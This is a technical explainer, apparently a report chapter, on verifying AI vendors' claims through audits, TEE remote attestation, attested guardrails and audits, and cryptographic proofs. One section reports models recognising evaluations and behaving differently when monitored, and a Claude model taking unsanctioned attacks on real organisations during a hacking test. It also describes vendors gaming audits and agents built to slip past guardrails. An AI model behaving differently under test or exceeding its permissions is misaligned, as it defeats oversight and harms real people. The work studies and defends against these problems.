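All of these results assume that testers receive the same service as customers, but a vendor that recognises test traffic can treat it differently. Regulators have already had this problem with Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements on its platforms. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators' searches then made the platform look better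 than it would have looked to its users.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved a limit on what an auditor can establish through questions alone. Their auditor measures the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, for example on loans. After the audit, the company may change any of its model's answers except those the auditor saw, since the auditor could ask those questions again. If the model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the ones the auditor saw don't constrain the rest, so no strategy for choosing questions can do better than picking them at random.

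The theorem covers yes-or-no decisions and fairness between groups, so it doesn't apply directly to chatbots. The underlying difficulty probably applies to them too, because large language models are also very flexible. The researchers argue that regulators should be able to do more than send questions.

A company that knows the audit questions in advance may need to falsify very few answers to pass. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an audit with 400 questions, split equally between two groups, in which the gap between the groups' rates exceeds the permitted limit by one percentage point. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by 1/200, or half a point, so changing two answers is enough to pass.

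The auditor can include questions to which it already knows the system's real answer, perhaps from asking them earlier through the public API. If the company falsifies m of n answers and cannot recognise the k check questions, the chance of catching it is:

1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

With 20 check questions, the chance of catching a company that changes 2 of 400 answers is only 9.5%, but it rises to 88% if the company changes 40. The 2026 paper therefore proposes that the company answer a much larger set of questions, while cryptography conceals which answers the auditor reads. It proves that hiding the same gap then takes substantially more false answers. The company has to take part in the protocol, so this is a much more realistic option for a regulator with legal powers than for an ordinary customer.

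Customers and independent researchers can make their tests harder to recognise. They can test without warning. The shadow API researchers did not contact the operators during their audit because doing so might have changed the service. Testers can also use prompts that resemble normal traffic, which is the main advantage of the rank-based test.

Using new test tasks also helps. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's tool choices. The small model passed AgentProv on the tasks it had trained on but failed on 12 new ones. The experiment covered only one pair of models, but it supports their advice to keep some tasks private and replace them regularly. A vendor that recognised the new tasks could still answer them with the genuine model.

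Sampling each task repeatedly increases a test's statistical power. With 20 tasks, AgentProv separated 66% of the 630 pairs using five answers per task, and all of them using 50. Testers also need to repeat the tests on different days.

### Models that suspect a test

A model can also behave differently in tests without the vendor arranging it. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as intended (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

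A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and neither the suspicion nor the belief necessarily changes its behaviour. A model that suspected a test in every conversation might also treat testers and customers alike. But 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the AISI findings, also reports that models sometimes changed their behaviour according to whether anyone was monitoring them.

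cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the system card for Mythos 5.2, which is Anthropic's published safety report for the model. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that the report gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the model would behave better or worse with real customers.

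Models do not always behave better when they suspect a test. In July 2026 AISI gave the earlier Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

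Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

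Ordinary-looking prompts disguise identity tests better than safety tests. A tester can check a model's identity by asking it to schedule meetings. But to find out whether the model refuses dangerous requests, the tester has to make some, and both the vendor and the model may recognise a request for help with a weapon as a test.

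## How remote attestation identifies running code

A vendor that recognises a behavioural test can arrange to pass it. Remote attestation can work even when the vendor expects it, because part of the machine signs the evidence, and the vendor should not be able to make that part sign a false statement. The vendor runs its program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor that protects the code and data inside it from the machine's operator.

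The usual names for the participants come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2023 as RFC 9334, an informational document rather than a formal standard. Suppose a bank will offer its customers a financial-advice agent from the fictional vendor ALICE only if ALICE's output filter is in place. ALICE's server is the attester, the machine whose state is in question. The bank is the relying party, which must decide whether to trust that machine. A security firm hired by the bank is the verifier, which examines the evidence. The chip maker is the endorser, which vouches that the hardware measures and signs correctly. Someone must also supply the reference value, the hash the verifier expects. One organisation can hold several roles, so a bank with the right staff could be its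 own verifier.

### The procedure, step by step

ALICE first loads its software into the TEE, and the system hashes the software before running it. This hash is called the measurement. Modern TEEs often hold a complete virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so the system has to measure several layers of software. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, permanent code in the device measures the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system), and the bootloader then measures the core of the operating system. Each layer measures the next before starting it, so a tampered layer is recorded before it can interfere.

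Many systems combine these measurements in a register, a small protected store that starts at zero. For each new component they calculate:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software has no other way to write to the register. The final value therefore depends on every component and the order in which they loaded, and a program that loads late cannot erase the evidence of what loaded before it.

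The verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable value that it uses only once. Without a nonce, ALICE could pass a check in June, save the signed result, change its software in July and send the June result to anyone who asked. The signature covers the nonce, so it must have been made after the verifier generated the nonce. A signed timestamp could also show that the signature is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no trustworthy clock.

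Next, the system signs the measurement, the nonce and sometimes other data. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers isolated environments called Nitro Enclaves, whose signed documents have optional fields for a nonce, a public key and any other data the program supplies. Each field holds up to 1,024 bytes, according to AWS's *Verifying the root of trust*. The program can generate a pair of keys inside the TEE, keep the secret one there and put the public one in the signed document. The bank can then encrypt its questions so that only the measured program can read them. Without this encryption, ALICE could show the bank evidence from a machine running the expected code and answer its questions from another.

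Finally, the verifier checks the evidence. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes three checks: the signature must be valid under the chip maker's certificates, the measurement must match a reference value that the verifier trusts, and the nonce must be fresh. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular holder. A higher authority signs the certificate for the signing key, and that authority's own certificate is signed in the same way, up to a root certificate that the verifier already has.

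A fresh nonce shows when the system signed the measurement, which may be long after it took the measurement. Attestation typically happens once, at startup, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* says that measurements of EC2 instances, the virtual machines Amazon rents out, reflect the state at startup, and that later changes to the software show up only after a restart. If ALICE's staff could log in to the running machine and edit the filter, the machine would still report the original measurement. The safer design gives nobody a way to log in. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* explains that customers can build such a machine and use attestation to prove to outsiders that they did.

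### A one-line change

Suppose ALICE's filter gives every answer a risk score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.8. ALICE publishes the program and builds it for a Nitro Enclave. As AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* shows, the build tool prints the measurements, each 96 characters long. The bank's verifier rebuilds the program, gets the same measurements and stores them as reference values.

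An ALICE employee later edits one line so that the filter blocks only scores above 1.8. The filter still scores every answer, but it will never block one. The table shows how the measurements would change, using invented and shortened values. PCR stands for platform configuration register.

| Measurement | What it covers | Reference value | Edited program | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | The whole image | 4c91… | b07e… | No |
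| PCR1 | Operating system core and startup files | 61d8… | 61d8… | Yes |
| PCR2 | The application | 9a3f… | 17c2… | No |
| PCR8 | The certificate that signed the image | e5b4… | e5b4… | Yes |

The verifier rejects the server because PCR0 and PCR2 differ from their reference values. The mismatch shows that something in the application changed, but not what. Correcting a spelling mistake in the program would cause the same failure, so ALICE has to publish new reference values with every update.

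PCR8 still matches because it depends only on the certificate ALICE used to sign the image. AWS recommends combining PCR8 with a measurement of the host machine's assigned role for rules that keep working when the image changes. This is convenient for a company controlling access to its own data, but it would be a poor rule for the bank, because a verifier that checked only PCR8 would accept any program ALICE signed. ALICE could not escape the check by starting the enclave in debug mode, because the measurements would then be all zeros.

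### What a match depends on outside the chip

A match shows that the server loaded the software that corresponds to the reference value. If ALICE supplied only that value, the bank knows that the server loaded the software ALICE specified, but not what that software does.

The bank can examine published source code, but the TEE measures the finished program, so somebody has to build the source and compare the result with the TEE's measurement. Even honest people often get different files from the same source, because build tools can insert the date, the names of local folders or a slightly different version of a library. A reproducible build removes these differences, so everyone who follows the instructions gets the same file and the same hash. Developers can already do this for whole machine images. When AWS (2025) launched attestation for EC2, the forum post *AWS Announces EC2 Instance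 Attestation; Day one support for NixOS* described a tool for building bit-for-bit reproducible images.

ALICE might still run the published version for the bank and give another customer a different version with its own reference value. A transparency log, a public record to which vendors can add software versions, makes this hard to hide. Nobody can alter or remove an old entry without being detected, because the log's operator publishes a hash that depends on every entry, and outsiders can compare the hashes they receive. If customers accept only measurements that appear in the log, ALICE has to publicly record every version it uses. But nobody has to approve the entries, so a harmful version can pass the check until someone examines it.

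Someone who understands the code therefore has to read it. Suppose ALICE's program fetches its blocking threshold from ALICE's website each time it starts. The source is public, the build is reproducible, the version is in the log and the measurement matches, yet ALICE can raise the threshold to 1.8 at any time. A careful reader would notice the line that fetches the threshold, but would also need to look for similar gaps in the program's libraries and check again after each update.

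Few customers will do all this themselves. A draft format for reference values, listed in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* in March 2026, says that it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise the evidence and that they typically leave this to a verifier. It then matters who chooses the verifier. Birkholz and colleagues describe two arrangements. In one, which they compare to a passport, ALICE sends its evidence to a verifier, gets back a signed result and shows it to every customer. In the other, which they compare to an employer's background check, the bank receives ALICE's evidence and forwards it to a verifier. A bank that accepts a signed result from ALICE should find out which reference values the verifier allows and who read the code behind them.

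### Large models

A filter may be only a few megabytes, but the weights of the Qwen3.5 version NVIDIA used in its speed tests take up roughly 400 gigabytes (397 billion weights at 8 bits each). Developers usually store files this large separately from the program, which loads them after it starts, so the program's measurement does not automatically cover them.

The program can close this gap by hashing the weights itself. If it contains the expected hash and loads only a matching file, its own measurement indirectly identifies the weights. It can also include the computed hash in the data that the system signs. In both designs, the evidence about the weights depends on the hashing code, so whoever reviews the program has to check that code too. Bicakci proposes a signed record that links each grant evaluation to measurements of the model and the scoring rubric. An auditor could then confirm,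 without seeing the weights, that the agency had used the declared model.

In a design that NVIDIA describes, a model's weights stay encrypted until the machine passes attestation, and a separate service then releases the key. This keeps a cloud company from copying ALICE's model, but it does little on its own to show ALICE's customers which model they are getting, because ALICE chooses which file to encrypt.

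### Attesting GPUs

Large models do most of their calculations on GPUs, chips that perform many operations at once, and a processor's TEE does not automatically protect them. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU. On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, this mode requires a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, features for running protected virtual machines. For AMD processors, NVIDIA recommends the newer SEV-SNP, which also protects against tampering with memory (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

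*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) traces how a Hopper GPU proves its state. A checking program inside the protected virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case a compromised driver supplied a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates have been revoked. The GPU then returns a signed report with 64 measurements of components such as its configuration and its firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip). The program compares the measurements with signed lists of allowed values downloaded from NVIDIA.

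These measurements identify the state of the GPU, not the model running on it. A remote customer also needs evidence about the virtual machine, which contains the checking program and the code that loads the weights. NVIDIA runs a verification service that checks the GPU's report and the processor's measurements together.

Outsiders cannot inspect the GPU's firmware the way they could inspect ALICE's published filter. Gu and colleagues found that the only open-source component was the kernel module, a part of the driver that runs on the CPU. They could not establish which of two security processors on the chip generates the attestation report, because NVIDIA's patents and a conference presentation conflicted. A matching GPU measurement therefore shows that the chip is running firmware NVIDIA approves, but customers have to trust NVIDIA about what that firmware does.

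A 400-gigabyte model would need at least five of the 80-gigabyte GPUs that Gu and colleagues used. The verifier needs evidence about every GPU that holds part of the model, because one unchecked chip could change the answers. NVIDIA offers a mode for servers with eight Hopper GPUs in which attestation covers the GPUs and the four switches that connect them. But data travels between those GPUs unencrypted, and Gu and colleagues warn that someone who intercepted it might be able to read or alter it. The verifier could not detect this from the measurements, which would still match. On Blackwell, NVIDIA also encrypts these connections, for up to eight GPUs in one protected virtual machine.

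As of December 2026, NVIDIA lists support for Hopper, Blackwell and its newest generation, Rubin. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 system puts 72 GPUs and 36 processors in a single protected domain. NVIDIA presented this feature in January 2026 and expected partners to sell the system from the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). The abstract of a June talk by NVIDIA at the CC Summit (2026) still called it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system.

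### Whom the customer has to trust

Attestation reduces the need to trust the vendor, but the customer then has to trust whoever built the measuring system and issued its certificates.

| System | Who builds the part that measures and signs | Who issues the root certificate | Must the customer trust the cloud operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | AWS | AWS | Yes, because AWS is the operator |
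| Intel TDX | Intel | Intel | Not for the secrecy or integrity of the code |
| AMD SEV-SNP | AMD | AMD | Not for the secrecy or integrity of the code |
| NVIDIA's GPU mode on Hopper and Blackwell | NVIDIA for the GPU, Intel or AMD for the processor | NVIDIA, plus Intel or AMD | Not for the secrecy or integrity of the code |

On AWS, the signed document is produced by the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server into virtual machines. AWS writes the hypervisor, runs the servers and issues the certificates. On EC2 machines, two registers that would normally describe the earliest startup code contain constant values, so they provide no evidence about that code. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* says this allows AWS to update the code safely. A bank checking ALICE may accept this reliance on AWS, because a customer would need AWS's help to cheat. The attestation is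 much weaker evidence about Amazon's own AI services, where Amazon would be vouching for itself. AWS does make attestation available for large models, and its *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists machine types with NVIDIA GPUs and with Amazon's own Trainium chips.

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are designed to protect a virtual machine from the cloud operator. The operator's hypervisor cannot read or change the protected machine, but the operator can still switch it off. TDX relies on a software module that Intel signs, while SEV-SNP relies on a separate security processor inside the AMD chip. In both systems, the attestation signature traces back to the chip maker. With Vera Rubin, NVIDIA supplies both the processor and the GPU, so the customer depends on one chip maker instead of the two involved in earlier systems.

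The certificate issuer also decides how to deal with a signing key that may have leaked. AWS issues enclave certificates that expire after three hours and tells verifiers to turn off the check for revoked certificates. NVIDIA's verification program checks for revocation each time, so it depends on a correct response from NVIDIA's online service.

These protections also assume limits on physical tampering with the machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur place sophisticated physical attacks outside the scope of NVIDIA's protection. That assumption is easier to accept when ALICE rents a server from a large cloud company than when ALICE owns the server and can open it.

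Companies sell much of this technology to protect a model's owner from the cloud operator, so a customer should check who receives the evidence. In NVIDIA's "Confidential Bare-Metal" option, an AI company takes over whole machines in someone else's data centre and verifies them itself. That could assure ALICE that its host cannot steal its model. The bank would learn nothing about the filter unless ALICE also gave it signed evidence and enough information to interpret that evidence.

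## Attesting a guardrail or a completed safety audit

A measurement identifies a program, but a bank considering the fictional vendor ALICE's financial adviser wants to know whether that program makes the answers safer. Two published prototypes try to address this question. Proof-of-Guardrail gives customers evidence that a known guardrail checked a particular answer. Attestable Audits gives them evidence that a model received a particular score on a safety test and that the same model wrote the answer.

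### A public guardrail around a private agent

ALICE may want to keep the agent it paid to develop secret but still prove that its fact-checker is running. Jin and colleagues at Sahara AI make this possible by splitting the software in two. The public part is a wrapper, a program that contains the guardrail and its settings. The TEE measures the wrapper as it starts. ALICE then loads the private part, the agent and its instructions, so the measurement does not depend on them. Customers can compare the measurement with one computed from the published wrapper, without seeing the agent.

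This only works if the agent cannot bypass the wrapper. The prototype uses OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that can use tools and chat with people on messaging platforms, with GPT-5.1 as its language model. OpenClaw can reach the model only through a relay that the wrapper runs inside the TEE. Every input, proposed tool call and answer passes through the relay, which applies the guardrail.

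For each answer, the wrapper calculates a hash:

d = H(question, answer)

The TEE's signed document contains d and the wrapper's measurement. The customer checks the signature, compares the measurement with the expected value, and recalculates d from the text on the screen. The customer needs the last check because the vendor usually carries messages between the customer and the TEE, for example through its account on Telegram. If ALICE's staff rewrote an answer on the way, the recalculated hash would not match d.

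The team's working demonstration is weaker than this design because it signs a hash of only the answer. A customer can confirm that the guarded agent produced the text, but not which question it answered. "Yes, that is a sensible plan" may be good advice about an emergency fund but terrible advice about putting $20,000 into a new cryptocurrency. A bank should insist on the version that covers both the question and the answer.

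The demonstration also produces evidence only when the customer asks for it or the agent offers it because a question seems important. Sahara AI tells customers to compare PCR2, the application's measurement. Comparing PCR0 too would be safer, because it covers the whole image.

### Running and working

The team tested the prototype by tampering with it in three ways. When they changed a line of the guardrail's code, the measurement failed to match in all 10 attempts. When they changed a random byte of the signed document, the signature was invalid in all 100 attempts. When they changed the answer shown to the user, the hash failed to match in all 100 attempts.

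Hashes and signatures should catch all of these changes, so the results mainly show that the team built the prototype correctly. The tests covered altered code and data but not attacks on the hardware. The team explicitly assumes that Amazon's system measures the code correctly and protects the signing keys.

The tests also don't show whether the guardrail makes good decisions. Llama Guard 3, as noted earlier, caught only 54% of unsafe items. Of the items it flagged, 59% were unsafe, but this figure, called precision, depends heavily on how common unsafe items are. The published scores imply that unsafe items made up a little under a quarter of that test set, and most services would probably see a much smaller share.

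Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are unsafe and the guardrail performs as it did in the test. It would catch 54 of the unsafe items and miss 46. It would also flag about 1,100 safe items, because it wrongly flagged 11% of safe items in the test. Fewer than one in twenty of its warnings would be correct. An attestation would also be valid for the 46 misses, because the guardrail did run on them.

The fact-checking tool Loki has a similar problem, because it rejected 39% of the true items in its test. A vendor whose customers keep losing correct answers has a commercial reason to loosen the checker. If the vendor published the loosened version with a new reference value, attestation would work as well as before.

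The paper warns against calling this proof of safety, but a Sahara AI blog post describes the extra delay as a manageable tradeoff for "verifiable safety". In *ClawGuard*, the company's announcement of the prototype, Jin is more careful and promises only "honesty about what is running". Even that is too broad, because the agent's private instructions are also running and customers can't see them.

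### The unattested outside call

Llama Guard 3 ran outside the TEE. The wrapper sent each item to OpenRouter, the reseller discussed earlier, and acted on the reply. GPT-5.1 also ran outside the TEE, and Loki relied on web searches. The attestation covers the code that makes these calls, including which service it contacts and which model it requests, but not the model that produces the reply.

This brings back the problem of model substitution, because OpenRouter can send requests for one model to hosts that behave quite differently. If a host answered with a compressed or unrelated model instead of Llama Guard 3, the customer's three checks would still pass.

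Sahara AI suggests certificate pinning, which makes the wrapper accept a connection only from a service whose certificate it already knows. Pinning can prove which company answered but not which model the company ran. The team lets whoever checks the evidence decide whether to trust the outside services.

A reviewer should also check what the wrapper does when an outside service fails. If ALICE's wrapper let answers through unchecked, as Microsoft's Azure filter does during an outage, their evidence would look the same as the evidence for checked answers. The reviewer can learn how the wrapper handles failures from the published code, but a customer who only compares hashes cannot.

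The stronger solution is to run the guardrail model inside the TEE and have the wrapper hash its weights. The prototype's version of Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, and Attestable Audits has already run a compressed model of that size in the same kind of TEE, though slowly.

### An agent built to defeat its guardrail

Customers need the guardrail's code to be public so that they can check it, but ALICE can read the same code and look for weaknesses. Sahara AI warns that a malicious developer could craft an agent whose misleading answers get past the guardrail, and each of those answers would have a valid attestation.

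The wrapper offers some protection by adding a public instruction to the agent's system prompt. In the ALICE example, this instruction tells the agent to give balanced information and recommend a licensed adviser. Customers can confirm that the wrapper added this text, but they can't tell which instructions the model followed if ALICE's private ones conflict with it.

As a remedy, the team proposes that customers accept only guardrails that count as best practice. Most people who use an agent will never evaluate a guardrail, so the team expects researchers to set the standard through shared benchmarks and published attempts to break guardrails. This should help a lot with careless and cost-cutting vendors, who would have to run a guardrail that meets the standard. It helps less with a deceptive vendor, who can study the best guardrail for weaknesses as easily as any other.

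The private agent might also interfere with the wrapper. OpenClaw can execute tools, and the TEE does not measure the agent that ALICE loads. If a flaw in the wrapper let the agent run commands inside the TEE, the agent could bypass the guardrail and still obtain a valid attestation. Jin states that the prototype's assurance assumes this can't happen, and lists stronger limits on execution as future work.

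The paper recommends allowing vendors to load only text, such as prompts, and fixing any flaws in the wrapper. Text can still mislead the model, but it can't run as a program. A vendor with valuable private code would then have to publish it as part of the wrapper or keep it outside the TEE. That seems a reasonable condition for a bank to set when buying from a vendor it doesn't fully trust.

### From a safety audit to an answer

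A vendor may prefer to prove that its model passed a safety audit. This is difficult when the vendor and the auditor don't trust each other. The vendor doesn't want to give the auditor its weights, and the auditor doesn't want the vendor to see the questions and train the model to answer them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) puts both the weights and the questions inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Its procedure has three steps.

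The optional first step, called prepare, makes a large model small enough for the TEE. ALICE encrypts the model's weights so that only a TEE running the published program can read them. The TEE compresses the model, hashes the full and compressed versions, and signs the two hashes. This attestation links the compressed model to the full model it came from.

In the audit step, ALICE sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends an encrypted test program and set of questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents the model or the test program from interfering with anything else. It then publishes a single overall result in a transparency log. The attestation is meant to link the model's hash, a hash of the test program and questions, and the result.

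The paper is inconsistent about whether the attestation binds the result. The text says it does, but the pseudocode signs only the two hashes and publishes the result separately. A real system would have to sign the result as well, or somebody could attach a better score to a genuine attestation.

In the inference step, the TEE downloads the earlier attestations and ALICE loads its model. The TEE shuts down if the model's hash does not match the one on record. Otherwise, the customer sends an encrypted prompt and receives an answer with a new attestation, which links the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. If the answer is harmful, the customer can give this attestation to a regulator as evidence that an audited model produced the answer.

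Each session starts in a fresh TEE with empty memory, so nothing remains from an earlier customer. That is good for privacy, but an assistant that remembers its users would need a different design.

This procedure deals with two problems in behavioural testing. ALICE can't learn the questions in advance from the audit, and it can't pass with one model and answer customers with another. But the model may still recognise the questions as a test and behave differently with customers, even though attestation shows that the same weights were used for both.

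The procedure also audits only the model, not the whole system ALICE sells, so it would not cover a guardrail, private system prompt or tools that ALICE added later. To cover them, the auditor would have to test the complete system inside the TEE, and ALICE would have to serve customers that same system.

### Auditing a compressed copy

Schnabl and colleagues tested their method on Llama 3.1 8B, which they compressed to about 4 bits per weight to fit into an AWS Nitro Enclave. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the results with those of the 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU.

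| Benchmark | Compressed model in the TEE | 16-bit model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions: share correct | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| XSum, news summaries: similarity to a reference | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| ToxicChat, user messages: share of toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The gap on MMLU is larger than chance would usually produce, but compression may not explain all of it, because the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could read at once. The same compressed model scored 52.6% and 48.6% on two machines without a TEE, a difference that Schnabl and colleagues attribute to randomness in how the model picks its words.

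The toxicity rates are close, but they are based on only 12 and 13 toxic answers. The Wilson interval for the compressed model runs from 1.4% to 4.1%, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. In a separate comparison outside the TEE, versions compressed to 2, 4 and 8 bits gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers out of 500. The researchers say this might mean that heavy compression has little effect on toxicity, but counts this small are weak evidence for it.

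The researchers suggest that a vendor could deploy the full model and present the audit of its compressed copy as a valid approximation. The attestation from the prepare step proves that one model came from the other, but not that they refuse the same requests. If compression made the model more cautious, the full model would be more dangerous than the audit indicated. Compression could also damage the safety training, so that a good model fails the audit.

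A vendor can avoid the problem by serving the compressed model that passed the audit, or by using a TEE large enough for the full model. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a GPU with a TEE could run the uncompressed Llama model, but that models too big for one GPU would still need the prepare step. NVIDIA's newer systems can protect several GPUs together, so that limit is now less severe.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) has since reported an audit of an uncompressed commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on an NVIDIA H100 GPU inside a TEE. The questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. The auditing institute AVERI decrypted the outputs, and its staff judged them. In a second test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts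 about harmful content.

The audit kept the weights and questions secret, but outsiders still have to place a lot of trust in Google. Google owned the model and the cloud service, and its systems also signed and verified the attestation report. Some of Google's code could not be inspected, because rewriting the model with only open-source components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Trask and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders can't reproduce the builds of the operating system that ran inside the TEE.

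The design also gives customers who use Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite no evidence that they are getting the weights AVERI tested, because the parties shut down the TEE once they have the results. The inference step in Attestable Audits is meant to provide that evidence, but so far it exists only in a small prototype.

### Weak tests and selective results

A valid attestation of a weak benchmark is still weak evidence of safety, because the TEE signs the result regardless of how good the test is. Of the three benchmarks that Schnabl and colleagues ran, only ToxicChat measured harmful answers. About 1.8% of its prompts are attempts to bypass the model's safety training, so a sample of 500 contains roughly nine. A model could fail on all nine and still have an overall toxicity rate below 2%. The score also came from a small classifier that labelled each answer as toxic or not, and such classifiers make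 mistakes.

Customers see only a hash of the questions, so they may find it hard to notice that a test is weak and have to rely on whoever approved it. In the design from Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor agrees the code and questions with a regulator, which makes the regulator's judgement at least as important as the cryptography. An old score can also become misleading. If researchers discover a new way to get around the model's safeguards in August, the attestation of its June audit will still be valid in September.

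Vendors can also run many audits and show customers only the favourable ones, as Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit*, a separate proposal with nearly the same name. Suppose a regulator allows at most 10 toxic answers in 500 prompts, and ALICE's model has a true rate of 2.4%, or 12 in 500. The model would pass about one audit in three by luck. If ALICE ran five independent audits with fresh questions, it would have a nearly 90% chance of passing at least one, and the attestation for that audit would be genuine.

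Imamura recommends that customers and regulators specify the audit they require in advance instead of accepting whatever the vendor presents. That prevents the vendor from choosing an easy test, but ALICE could still repeat the required audit until it passed. A transparency log would expose the repeated attempts only if it had to include every attempt, including failures.

Imamura's main proposal is for private code. A vendor that wants to keep its filter secret can't use Proof-of-Guardrail, which requires a published guardrail. In Imamura's design, one TEE compiles the secret source code and signs hashes of the source and the compiled program. Another runs automated checks on the same source, such as a search for security flaws, and signs the findings. If the source hashes from the two TEEs match, and the compiled program's hash matches the one from the live server, the customer knows that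 the running program was compiled from the code that produced those findings.

The programs that do the compiling and checking must be public, or the customer would be trusting a different secret. Imamura's prototype covers only the checking stage, using a security scanner to examine a Python script. An approach like this could show that a secret filter has no known security flaws. Customers would still need someone to test the filter on harmful answers to learn whether it blocks them.

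### Attesting other properties

Attestable Audits is a form of property attestation, in which a TEE computes some fact about a model or its data and signs the result. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) applies this to model cards, the short documents in which developers describe how they trained and tested a model. The system can attest the make-up of the training data, the training process, a test score, or the link between one input and its output. Duddu and colleagues demonstrated it on small classifiers, the largest with about 15 million parameters.

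PAL*M (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to language models, including Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 GPU. It can attest compression, fine-tuning, evaluations and whole chat sessions. A session attestation includes a hash of the conversation so far, so a vendor could not pass off an answer from one conversation as a reply in another.

Vendors can chain these attestations. One might show that a company fine-tuned a model on a certain dataset, another that the resulting model got a certain score, and a third that the same model generated the answer a customer received. The chain would reveal a swapped model at any stage, but it can't make up for a poor test. Duddu and colleagues accept that attestation guarantees which computation took place but doesn't guarantee that it was the right one. They want trusted organisations to certify the quality of the test data.

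### The two prototypes and the six questions

For Proof-of-Guardrail, the component in the table below is the guardrail. For Attestable Audits, it is the audited model.

| Question | Proof-of-Guardrail | Attestable Audits |
|---|---|---|
| Is the component present? | Yes for the guardrail's code. A guardrail model reached through an outside service is not covered. | Yes. The TEE loads the model and checks its hash before answering. |
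| Is it the named version? | Yes for the code, if the customer has a trustworthy reference value. No for an outside model. | Yes, by the hash of its weights. If the audit used a compressed copy, the score belongs to that copy. |
| Did it run on this answer? | Yes for an attested answer, provided the private agent cannot bypass the wrapper. | Yes for an attested answer. |
| Does it run on all traffic? | Not shown. Each attestation covers one answer. | Not shown. Each attestation covers one answer. |
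| Does it work? | Not shown. Somebody has to test the guardrail separately. | Only as far as the benchmark measures safety. |
| Is it still there next month? | Only if customers check new attestations next month. | Only if customers check new attestations next month. The audit score itself may be out of date. |

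## Proofs and recomputation without trusted hardware

With remote attestation, the customer has to trust a chip maker. Two other approaches avoid this. The vendor can attach a mathematical proof to an answer, or someone with a copy of the model can recompute some of the vendor's answers and compare the results.

### From commitment to verification

A zero-knowledge proof lets a vendor show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing secret inputs, such as a model's weights. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied zkSNARKs, a compact type of zero-knowledge proof, to test scores, including safety checks. Their method lets a vendor prove that a model with fixed, private weights achieves a stated score on public test inputs.

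Suppose the fictional vendor ALICE wants to prove that its advertised model wrote an answer. It first publishes a commitment, a short string that ties ALICE to one set of weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) computes this string by hashing pieces of the model, then hashing the hashes together until one remains.

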